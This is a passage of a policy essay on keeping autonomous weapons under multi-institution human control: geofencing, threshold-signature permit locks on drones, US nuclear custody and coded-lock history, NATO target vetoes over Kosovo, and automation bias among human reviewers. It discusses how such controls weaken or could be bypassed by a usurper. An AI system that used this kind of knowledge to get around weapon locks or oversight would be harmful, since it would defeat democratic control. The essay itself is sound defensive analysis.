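A national legislature could apply California's idea to the armed forces by requiring positive approval before any automated weapon is given a domestic role. It could also require geofencing, which Forethought suggests as one way to make these weapons harder to use against domestic opposition.

A geographic limit has the advantage that location is much easier to check than purpose. A position sensor can show that a coastal drone is ten kilometers inland, but not whether a crowd is violent. Inspectors could test the limit before delivery, and the president wouldn't get around it by calling a protest a rebellion. How well engineers can protect such a limit from the drone's owner is a separate question.

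A veto based on location can't separate good uses from bad ones in the same place. If the capital is a port, the drones that protect it from hostile ships are already within reach of the parliament. Air defense is a harder case because the capital is one of the places an enemy is most likely to attack. Keeping all autonomous weapons out of the city would help protect the parliament from a usurper, but would also leave it more exposed to missiles.

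The same objection applies to a vote on every domestic role. After an earthquake, drones can find people under rubble, and people would die during a day's debate. An incoming missile may leave only a few minutes to respond. If a legislature required a new vote each time, commanders would ignore the rule or the public would demand its repeal after the first disaster.

Germany's Basic Law treats natural disasters and grave accidents separately from insurrection, and lets soldiers help with them under much simpler procedures. In 2012 the constitutional court accepted that soldiers may even use military weapons in a disaster of catastrophic scale, but said that a crowd of demonstrators does not count as one. A government therefore can't use the disaster rules to send armed drones against a protest, whatever damage it fears.

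A legislature could build on this by voting on standing permissions in advance. Unarmed search drones could fly anywhere. Interceptors could protect the capital if they can hit only objects in the air, and coastal drones could patrol the harbor if they can't attack targets on land. Any machine able to attack people on the ground would stay outside the country's towns until the approvers voted to allow it in for a particular place, purpose and period. The permissions should expire so that the government has to ask again.

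Dallas suggests that such distinctions may not last. An unarmed search drone can quickly be fitted with a grenade, and new software might let an interceptor dive at a car. The approval should therefore take into account what a machine could do after a few hours of modification, and any change to its payload or targeting software should end the permission. A transfer to another agency, such as from the navy to the border patrol, should also require a new vote.

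Detection needs a separate solution. Forethought suggests that governments keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and have software flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. For the drones, the legislature could receive their locations and operating modes directly and get an alert when 400 of them leave the coast. The military could reasonably worry that an enemy might steal the same data. Delaying the feed would reduce that risk, but with a two-hour delay, the drones would reach the capital before the legislature learned that they had left the coast.

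Kavanaugh's courthouse is the hardest case for this rule because the mob is real, the danger is immediate and nobody has approved a suitable role in advance. The best reply is that the rule applies only to machines. The president could still send police, marshals and, where the law allows, soldiers, who can look at the crowd and decide whether the order makes sense. That works as long as the country has enough of them. If most of the army and police are machines, the president may have to choose between breaking the rule and losing the courthouse. A legislature that wants a domestic veto therefore also has to keep a human force large enough to handle such emergencies.

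## Can a system be locked so that no single institution can switch it on?

A law that keeps armed drones out of the capital works only if somebody at the depot obeys the law instead of the president. A lock could make the law depend less on that obedience. The 400 drones would stay in a military depot, under officers the president chose, but their weapons wouldn't work until several other institutions released them. This would build an activation veto into the drones. The United States has tried something similar with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and enough records are public to show how those controls worked and how they weakened.

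### Civilian custody of the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of American nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners. The AEC held the bombs from the start of 1947 (about 13 that April), while the armed forces had the bombers. Peter Feaver's study *Guarding the guardians* traces "assertive" civilian control, in which civilians keep custody of the weapons instead of relying only on soldiers to obey orders, to this law.

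The armed forces soon asked for custody of the bombs. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), they argued in 1948 that a fighting force needs a single chain of command, and that things go wrong when one function is "controlled by two masters". They also argued that crews had to handle the bombs in peacetime to trust them in war. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for anyone but their designers to keep reliable. In July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defense secretary asked President Harry Truman to transfer the bombs to the armed forces, and Truman refused.

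But the AEC already depended on the military it was supposed to check. At a storage site called Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs, and the AEC had no staff to replace them.

When the Korean War began in 1950, President Truman sent bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the cores in the United States, so nobody overseas could use a bomb until a plane brought its core. In 1951 Truman gave the Air Force some cores. The AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, telephoned the White House when he found out about the request for them, but Truman had already decided.

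From 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower left bombs of more than 600 kilotons with the AEC even when they were at bomber bases or on ships. Stationing AEC civilians on warships proved impractical, so in 1956 the AEC began appointing the ships' commanding officers as its custodians. The officer who commanded the ship was then also responsible for keeping its weapons in AEC custody. The same year, after an exercise exposed delays, Eisenhower approved a rule that all finished weapons still with the AEC would pass to the military automatically if a senior commander declared a defense emergency.

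By mid-1959 the United States had more than 12,000 nuclear weapons, and the military had custody of about 82 percent of them. The AEC could still delay transfers. In February 1961 its acting chairman held back a transfer that Eisenhower had ordered four days before leaving office, so that President Kennedy could review it. The Joint Chiefs protested. In May Kennedy approved most of the plan but stopped further deliveries for allied forces.

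In 1966 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody of the last 1,800 or so weapons it held, about 6 percent of the stockpile. They were already at military sites, and the change would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson agreed in February 1967. By then many warheads sat on missiles that had to be ready within minutes, and having a separate custodian had come to seem incompatible with that readiness.

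The AEC never had a veto over the president, who appointed its commissioners and could order a transfer at any time. Its history is better evidence of how exceptions weaken a check on the armed forces. Each exception had a credible military reason, usually the time it took to hand over a weapon. Commanders will make the same argument about drones, so a lock on drones should not require a handover in an emergency.

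### Two keys for one missile

The Thor missiles in Britain came closest to a system that no single institution could switch on. The Royal Air Force operated 60 of these nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. With slower weapons, such as the Honest John rocket, American custodians could keep a plug that the warhead needed and insert it after an authorized order. Having to reinsert a vital part would have delayed a Thor launch too much. According to the US Department of Defense, launching Thor instead required two keys in the control panel, one held by an American custodian and the other by an officer of the missile unit.

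The two officers answered to different governments, so neither government could fire a missile unless it persuaded, deceived or overpowered the other's officer. Britain had less control over other American weapons, because no British officer held a key to them. It could hope to be consulted before they were used, but American officials wanted to keep the understandings on consultation loose to protect their "freedom of action", according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records.

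Control was similarly divided inside the United States. As late as January 1969, state National Guard units staffed more than half of the country's active air defense sites, some with nuclear Nike Hercules missiles. Guard members were not Defense Department employees and couldn't have custody of the warheads, so a federal detachment at each site controlled the arming plug. The missiles had to respond quickly to bombers, which shows that divided control can still allow a fast response if both institutions have people at the site.

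However, someone can take a key from its holder by force. NATO's military headquarters defined American custody to mean that taking a weapon without permission would require "an act of force", but never specified how much force. In early 1960 its commander had two planes in each of several allied squadrons on 15-minute alert, carrying American bombs. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases later that year. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, recalled seeing a single young American with a rifle guarding foreign planes that carried nuclear bombs.

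The committee seriously doubted that this was legal, because American law prohibited foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. It also complained that the executive branch had avoided Congress. Since 1958 Congress had had 60 days to reject formal nuclear agreements with allies, but the administration had made many arrangements through other agreements, some between armed services, that Congress never reviewed. The committee recommended a lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

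### Coded locks

Kennedy and his national security adviser halted deliveries of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying "permissive links", later known as permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces (The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962)). The National Security Council gave the program the highest national priority in March 1963 (US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963)).

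Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had set out the options in an attached memo. Longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that disabled the weapon until the lock received a preset number. Bombs that couldn't easily take this lock would get a combination lock over the socket for their arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs and for short-range missiles in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner expected the program to cost about $23 million and to finish by August 1964.

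He listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest. A lock could stop a single disturbed person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis, or keep a weapon from working after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it. He thought the equipment would probably be decisive against a disturbed person and would deter troops. He didn't think it could fully achieve the fourth aim unless engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Stopping someone from using the state's own drones in a coup falls under the fourth aim, and is harder still because that person would also have the state's engineers.

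Military planners worried that locks would make weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the hardware was simple and that the difficulty was getting the code to the right people in time. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency the government could give it to the custodian at the base, which would restore the existing level of readiness. Doing so would also return control to its existing level, so the same lock can provide a strong veto or almost none, depending on who holds the code.

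### Were the codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order didn't cover Minuteman, a long-range missile based in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding whether to lock it, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Minuteman eventually got an "enable" code, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force kept it set to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about delays than about unauthorized launches.

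After the claim that the Minuteman launch code was eight zeros drew wide attention in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military denied ever using that code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on a report in *Foreign Policy*.

Blair (2015) based his rebuttal on the missile's unclassified manuals. The 1973 edition instructs crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist he cites has no step for entering another number. That supports his account, though he was defending his own claim. If the zeros were only a resting position, it is hard to explain how the crew would have entered the real code.

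Blair's best evidence is a passage he quotes from the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes a plan to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. If the crews had the code in the room before 1977, it gave nobody outside the room a veto, whatever its digits were. The Air Force made the change partly to save money. It wanted fewer launch officers, each working more frequent shifts, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep and needed a safeguard for those hours.

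Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch the missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Both belong to the Defense Department, and an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The system protects against a launch by a rogue crew but wasn't designed to prevent one ordered by a rogue president.

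### A permit for 400 drones

A modern lock could use digital signatures to give the keys to separate institutions and avoid a last-minute exchange of codes. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without being able to forge one. The factory would put a public key into a small lock chip between each drone's computer and its weapon. The drone could always fly, but its weapon would stay disabled unless the chip had a valid signed permit.

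No single institution would have the private key. Five institutions could each hold a share of it, and any three would have to agree to use it, an arrangement called threshold approval. The five might be the supreme court, the two chambers of the legislature, a council of state governors and an independent audit office.

The mathematician Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret like this in 1979. For example, a secret of 7 can be hidden in the formula f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x² as its value at x = 0. The five institutions each receive one of the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three points determine the curve, so the first three institutions can calculate the secret as 3×12 − 3×23 + 40 = 7. Two points fit many different curves. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

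If the institutions rebuilt the key each time they needed it, whoever ran the computer could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this. In one common type, called Schnorr, the signature includes a number z = r + cx, where x is the private key, r is a random number for one use, and c depends on the text of the permit. With the same three institutions, the key is x = 3x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, so

z = (r₁ + 3cx₁) + (r₂ − 3cx₂) + (r₃ + cx₃).

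Each institution computes the part in its own brackets and sends only the result. The three results add up to a valid signature without anyone holding the whole key. The institutions can also create their shares jointly, so that no one has the whole key even at the start. Practical versions add steps to catch participants who cheat.

A simpler design would store five public keys in the chip and require three separate signatures. The record would show which institutions agreed, and this may be valuable to voters and prosecutors. A threshold signature usually doesn't show who signed, but it makes changing the keyholders easier because the 4,000 drones don't need to be updated. The old keyholders would have to destroy their shares, because any three who kept theirs could still sign.

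The permit itself would work as follows.

1. The navy asks for permission to arm named drones for a stated task, area and period.
2. Each institution reads the same text on its own equipment and decides whether to sign.
3. With three approvals, the navy loads the signed permit into the drones at the depot.
4. Before arming, each chip checks the signature, the drone's serial number, the software version, the time and the location.
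5. When the permit expires or the drone leaves the area, the chip disarms the weapon.

The permit has to list serial numbers because a drone can't count how many others are in the air. If the permit only said "400 drones", the navy could load it into all 4,000.

The coastal drones could carry a standing permit for the open sea, renewed every 30 days, and attack a hostile ship there without contacting anyone. An enemy couldn't disarm them by jamming the radio, because the permit would already be on board at launch. If the president sent them to the capital, which the permit doesn't cover, they would arrive with their weapons disabled. Someone seizing power would first have to win over three institutions or bypass the lock.

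A permit that works without a radio link is also hard to withdraw. If the institutions sign a 72-hour permit for drones in the capital and learn an hour later that the navy lied to them, the drones may stay armed for another 71 hours. A recall signal would help, but the people who lied could block it. Long permits therefore make more sense at sea than near a parliament, where permits should perhaps last a few hours at most.

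The location check can fail because enemies often jam satellite navigation, and a drone that has lost its position can't detect whether it has left the permitted area. Over the sea, it might reasonably estimate its position from speed and direction for a while. Near a city, it should disarm when its position is uncertain, although this could disable a drone that people need.

### What exists and what doesn't

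Engineers have built most of the parts for such a lock. Companies protect cryptocurrency with threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of key holders to take part, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one such scheme, FROST, in 2024. Phones and cars commonly reject software that lacks the maker's signature, and security certificates on the internet expire automatically.

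The internet's address system also shows that threshold approval can work for years. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the system, keeps its most important signing key in secure devices at two American sites. Each site has seven trusted people assigned to it, most of whom don't work for ICANN. At least three of them normally have to take part before the device will sign. They meet about four times a year and broadcast the event.

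In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of the keyholders at home, so several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes while the keyholders watched online. This was sensible and did no known harm, but it gave the keys to the organization that the keyholders were there to check, much as the AEC had done with its ship captains.

As far as is publicly known, no country has armed drones that need keys from a court or a legislature. Forethought suggests multi-party authorization but doesn't offer a design, so the combination described here is only a proposal. Nobody has shown that it would keep working despite salt water, battle damage and mistakes by tired mechanics, or that it would stop a government determined to defeat it.

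### How many keys?

With more required keys, a usurper has more institutions to win over, but a lawful government is also more likely to find one missing. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of being under the usurper's control, and that these chances are independent. Under a two-of-three rule, the usurper gets enough keys if exactly two keyholders are captured or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

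For three of five, the sum is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86 percent. Suppose instead that each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when the government has a lawful need. The table shows how often each rule would then fail.

| Keys required | Usurper can unlock the drones | Missing keyholders block lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
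| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The two columns match when a bare majority must agree, because it takes as many captured keyholders to unlock the drones as missing ones to block them. Under that rule, going from one key to three, five or seven lowers the risk of both unauthorized use and failure in lawful cases. Requiring every keyholder to agree almost eliminates unauthorized use, but the system then fails in about two out of five lawful cases.

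Lawful requests are also likely to be much more common than coups. If a country faces one coup attempt and 50 lawful requests in 50 years, a three-of-five rule would block about 0.4 lawful requests on average, a four-of-five rule about four, and a five-of-five rule about 20. A government whose coast had gone undefended 20 times would have removed the lock long before the coup. Forethought also argues that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition, and favors safeguards that sacrifice little military capability.

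Requiring all five keyholders to sign also lets one captured keyholder block activation. A usurper with a single ally among the five could keep the drones locked while an illegal militia marches on the parliament. If each keyholder has an independent 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is again 41 percent.

Requiring three of five keys protects much less if the president controls some of them from the start. If the president holds one key, he or she needs two of the other four, and the risk rises from 0.86 percent to 5.2 percent. If the president holds two, one of the remaining three is enough, and the risk is 27 percent. The defense ministry and the president's office should therefore not count toward the three. They would still have a veto, because they can refuse to request a permit.

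These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance of capturing a court or a legislature. If that chance were 30 percent for each keyholder, a lock requiring three of five keys would fail to stop a usurper 16 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that capturing one keyholder doesn't make capturing another more likely, but a usurper would try to capture several together.

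### Who looks after the lock?

A legislature has to require the lock when it buys the drones. Wiesner saw this in 1962 and urged that every future weapon have an electronic lock built into its circuits, so that locking it would always be an option. Bombs that couldn't easily take the new lock needed a cover over a socket instead. A lock that engineers add to a finished drone is likely to be easier to remove than one the drone's weapon needs in order to work, and the legislature has less leverage after it has paid. It could make the lock a condition of funding and refuse delivery of any drone that fires without a permit.

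After delivery, the lock's independence depends on who maintains it. The Chinese company DJI, a leading maker of consumer drones, used to block flights in some restricted areas unless the pilot obtained permission. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. Pilots were still bound by the law, but DJI alone had removed the technical limit by updating its software.

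For the coastal drones, the navy would need to change the flight software often, perhaps every week, to keep up with enemy jamming. The lock chip does a much simpler job and could run its own small program that rarely changes. The navy could then update navigation freely, while a change to the lock would need the same three of five approvals as a permit. New targeting software needs more care. If the permit names the software version, an update to targeting would invalidate the permit until the institutions had reviewed the new version.

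Hardware needs similar treatment. Mechanics have to open drones to repair them, and a damaged lock could leave an otherwise working drone useless in a war. An independent inspectorate could keep the spare lock chips, seal them into the drones after repairs, and check a random sample against the factory's records. It should also count the drones and visit the factory, since a secret batch without locks would defeat the system. The manufacturer shouldn't be able to change the chip on its own, because a usurper might control the manufacturer.

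These inspectors need enough staff and skill to do the work without the navy. At Site Baker, the AEC kept legal custody while soldiers did most of the maintenance, and after a few years the military could fairly ask what the civilians were adding. Eleven inspectors among 500 navy mechanics would be in the same position. The inspectors would also need a budget that the president can't cut, protection from dismissal, and the right to report directly to the legislature.

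Even a well-maintained lock probably won't hold forever against a government that has the drones, workshops and engineers, but how long it holds still matters a great deal. If removing the locks from 400 drones takes two weeks and dozens of specialists, a usurper can't use them at short notice, and any of the specialists might reveal the plan. An inspector who finds broken seals in the first week could warn the legislature before the drones can be used. The lock would offer much less protection against a president who had been in power for years and had replaced the inspectors.

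## Can several institutions approve each use of force?

A permit in the coastal drones would let three institutions decide where and when the drones may operate, but the drones would still select their own targets. Under an engagement veto, the institutions would have to approve each strike. If a president had persuaded them to grant a permit for the capital, they might still refuse the first strike. However, each approval would have to reach the drone by radio, so the drone couldn't fire while an enemy was jamming its signals.

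Most proposals for human control over AI weapons require only one person, normally an operator or a commander, to approve or supervise an attack. That person may notice that the software has mistaken a fishing boat for a warship, but belongs to the armed forces and takes orders that come from the president.

### Approval by one operator

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which four members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July, would require the defense secretary to identify each person responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force that involves AI. For intentionally lethal uses, the secretary's procedures would have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means oversight is enough, so an officer who watches the 400 drones on a screen and could stop them might satisfy the bill without approving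 any of their attacks.

For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to check every target against a second source that isn't "exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This may be the bill's most useful rule, though a satellite photo that software has already labeled might count as that second source. The bill exempts missile defense and other systems that intercept weapons fired at the United States or its forces. Within a year, the secretary would have to tell Congress how much the procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force.

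The bill covers "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems as well as autonomous weapons. It doesn't define "artificial intelligence-enabled", but the term could include software that recommends targets to people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that Directive 3000.09 leaves out such software, even though the software already influences decisions to kill.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that nearly all call for human control, though none fully defines it. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a clear chain of command, and Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require training and designs that help operators understand their weapons. Like the Senate committee's text on human judgment, these bills rely on people inside the Defense Department to judge each strike.

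In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed that Congress guarantee operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it and they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond faster would be exempt.

ARI bases the number partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars can take in the traffic around them. With less than about three seconds, people understand very little of the traffic, and after about seven seconds, extra time helps only a little. Choosing a target in a war is probably harder than working out where cars are on a road, so the study only weakly supports any exact figure.

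ARI's example suggests that five seconds is too short. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide, and ARI argues that with so little time it hardly matters whether the weapon is in automatic or manual mode. ARI calls the five-second delay a precondition for judgment and doesn't claim that the delay guarantees it.

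After the Tornado shootdown, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. Days later, an officer took that step by ordering launchers to "ready", apparently only to prepare them. The system fired automatically and killed a US Navy pilot. The officer either didn't know or didn't remember that the order would let the system fire.

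A five-second review of each target would hardly slow a usurper. If 400 drones each found one target in an hour, one officer loyal to the usurper could review all 400 in about 33 minutes.

### Nineteen governments over Kosovo

NATO came much closer to a multi-institution veto in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia from March to June to stop Yugoslav forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. None of NATO's 19 members could dismiss another's government, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that any of them could reject any target.

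NATO expected a short air campaign in the Kosovo war. Before the bombing began, it had approved about 50 targets, mostly air defenses, which it planned to hit within two days. The bombing lasted 78 days. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the best figures on target reviews. The commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, but 495 of them, about 64 percent, also needed approval from a higher level. This often took two more weeks, and over 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended.

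Leaders worried about civilian deaths canceled some targets at the last moment, after approving them, and some planes turned back on the way. In other cases, leaders approved only part of a plan. For example, officers who wanted to shut down an oil refinery submitted several targets there, but leaders approved only some of them, so the refinery could keep working.

The air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, later complained that politicians in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin were choosing his targets. According to Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, some governments refused only to let their own planes take part. He gave the target to another country if they answered in time, but had to cancel the strike if they answered after takeoff. France also claimed the right to stop every country from striking a target, and used it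 to protect a bridge in Belgrade.

Only the French type of refusal is the kind of veto needed against a coup. If a court could merely keep its own officials out of an attack, the president would carry on without them.

Short told the Senate that French vetoes had lengthened the war and increased the danger to pilots, CBS News reported. Some senior officers told GAO that the campaign took two or three times as long as it would have without political limits. Nobody can test that estimate, and it came from officers who had wanted more freedom to choose targets. GAO also noted that the alliance stayed united, perhaps because of those limits. Some officials told GAO they doubted members would have started the war if they had expected it to last almost three months. Short accepted that NATO's leaders would call the outcome an extraordinary success.

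Separate institutions caused only part of the two-week delays. American commanders and the White House also reviewed targets, so some of the wait came from within one government.

NATO never required this review for every target. Short could attack tanks and other mobile targets on his own authority. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* describes how some planes took off without assigned coordinates and searched for types of targets. Later in the war, the commanding general also gained the power to approve fixed targets if he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Short wanted to go further and have political leaders approve whole categories, such as power grids or arms factories, and give him a list of places he must not hit. Approving categories is closer to issuing a permit than to holding a veto on each strike, and it suits targets that move.

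### Approval for a nuclear first strike

An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the coded locks on the weapons don't change that. Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a bill that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Congress has not passed it.

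In 2017, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both professors at Columbia University, suggested a check that would be quicker than the Markey–Lieu bill's and could stay secret. Before a first strike, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general that it was lawful. But the president can dismiss both officials, while the Markey–Lieu bill relies on people the president can't fire.

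In the 1980s, Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the first use of nuclear weapons require approval from a committee of congressional leaders. Such a committee could meet quickly and in private, but it would probably be unconstitutional after *INS v. Chadha*, for the same reason that a committee can't veto a weapons contract.

The main objection to all these rules is that they could weaken deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because it wants to discourage a large conventional attack on its allies. If an enemy expected Congress to refuse to approve first use, it might risk such an attack, and an ally that lost confidence in American protection might build its own nuclear weapons. A public debate could also warn the enemy, which might hide its weapons or fire them before the vote.

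Supporters reply that a first strike usually leaves more time than retaliation. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the president may have ten minutes or less to decide after officers detect it and call. No legislature could vote in that time, so the Markey–Lieu bill does not restrict retaliation. A first strike in a conventional war would probably follow days or weeks of fighting, and Congress can move quickly when members agree, as in 1941, when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

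The reply is weaker when the president believes an enemy is about to launch. A first strike may then be as urgent as retaliation, and a false warning would do the most harm. The 2017 version of the Markey–Lieu bill lets the president decide whether the enemy has already launched, so a dishonest president could escape the rule by claiming that it had, unless someone else had to confirm the attack.

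A nuclear strike on another country is a poor way to seize power, so the case for this veto rests mainly on preventing reckless or mistaken use. Still, it is the best-developed proposal for requiring another branch of government to approve an individual attack. The Senate's draft defense bill requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" before anyone uses AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A president acting alone could probably meet that standard.

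### 2,000 targets in 96 hours

Congress might debate one nuclear strike for a day, but it could not do that for every target in a modern air war. In the first four days of the war in Iran, American forces used "over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 separate targets, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He gave the figures in a sworn declaration in June 2026 for a lawsuit over the power plant that serves xAI.

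Stanley credited Grok and the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. He had a reason to stress Grok's value, because the government wanted the court to dismiss the case. He didn't explain how operators had used Grok, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), and the filing didn't describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. His figure is therefore evidence of how fast people can attack with AI's help. Fully autonomous weapons could be faster.

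Two thousand targets in four days is one every 2.9 minutes. If three institutions each spent five minutes on every target, they would need 500 hours in total, which is slightly more than five reviewers on duty at all times. Eighteen people could do it, with two from each institution on each of three daily shifts.

The pace was above average at the start. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. The table applies the same method to that day and other cases.

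| Case | Targets | Period | Time per target at each institution | Reviewers on duty, all three institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, fixed targets | 778 | 78 days | 1 hour | 1.2 |
| Iran, first four days | 2,000 | 96 hours | 5 minutes | 5.2 |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 10.4 |
| Iran, first four days | 2,000 | 96 hours | 1 hour | 62.5 |
| 400 drones, one target each | 400 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 100 |

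In Kosovo, three institutions could have spent an hour on each of the 778 targets with little more than one reviewer on duty between them. NATO's governments probably took two weeks because they disagreed about the war, sent questions up through several levels and feared what voters would think of a mistake, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't have solved those problems.

Even 63 reviewers on duty would be a small expense for an armed force that can hit 2,000 targets in four days. They would need secret clearances, secure rooms and enough training to understand what they saw, but a legislature could pay for that. Reviewers could do much of the work before a war, because headquarters, bridges and airfields don't move. But approvals would have to expire, because intelligence goes out of date. Just Security notes that a strike hit an elementary school in Minab during the first days of the war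 in Iran, and that recent reporting indicates commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The Pentagon has not published a completed investigation.

Time is a harder limit than volume. Approval takes at least five minutes per target if the three institutions work at the same time, and 15 if they work one after another. By then, a truck-mounted missile launcher may have moved. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so adding reviewers would not help. This is why both the House bill and ARI exempt missile defense. A multi-institution veto would need the same exemption, limited to weapons that can hit only objects in the air.

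### Approval by habit

Five minutes is enough time to read a summary but may be too little to disagree with it, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than the evidence justifies.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in two experiments on decisions to kill, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Volunteers saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as friend or enemy. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to identify it as friend or enemy and decide whether a drone should fire. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteers could change their minds. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, but not that its answers were random. When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed their judgment more than half the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second. Their accuracy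 fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

The participants were students and people recruited online, and no lives were at stake. Experts may do better, but they can be misled too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category in 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

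Other results are less discouraging. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the problem leveled off among those who knew more, so training may help. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants didn't follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert giving the same advice. This is somewhat reassuring about machines, but reviewers would be no better a check if they deferred just as much to a general's staff.

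Real targeting adds time pressure and long shifts. An Israeli intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 about spending roughly 20 seconds reviewing each person the Lavender system had marked as a militant. The Israeli military denied that it let software decide who was a militant and said analysts had to check each target independently. If the officer's account is right, even requiring five minutes per target would achieve little unless reviewers had useful checks to carry out in that time.

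Several reviewers can reduce this problem if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each one wrongly accepts a bad target two-thirds of the time, the rate at which Holbrook's second group gave in to the robot. Three independent reviewers would all accept it about 30 percent of the time (0.67³), so they would stop about 70 percent of the bad targets. If all three read the same misleading summary and react alike, they would stop only a third, the same as one reviewer.

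Reviewers can all share the same error, as they did in the Kosovo war. On May 7, 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners believed the building was a Yugoslav military supply headquarters. Short insisted that every intended target had passed many tests and that military lawyers had reviewed each one. But the reviewers had started from the wrong location, so another approval based on the same file would not have prevented the strike.

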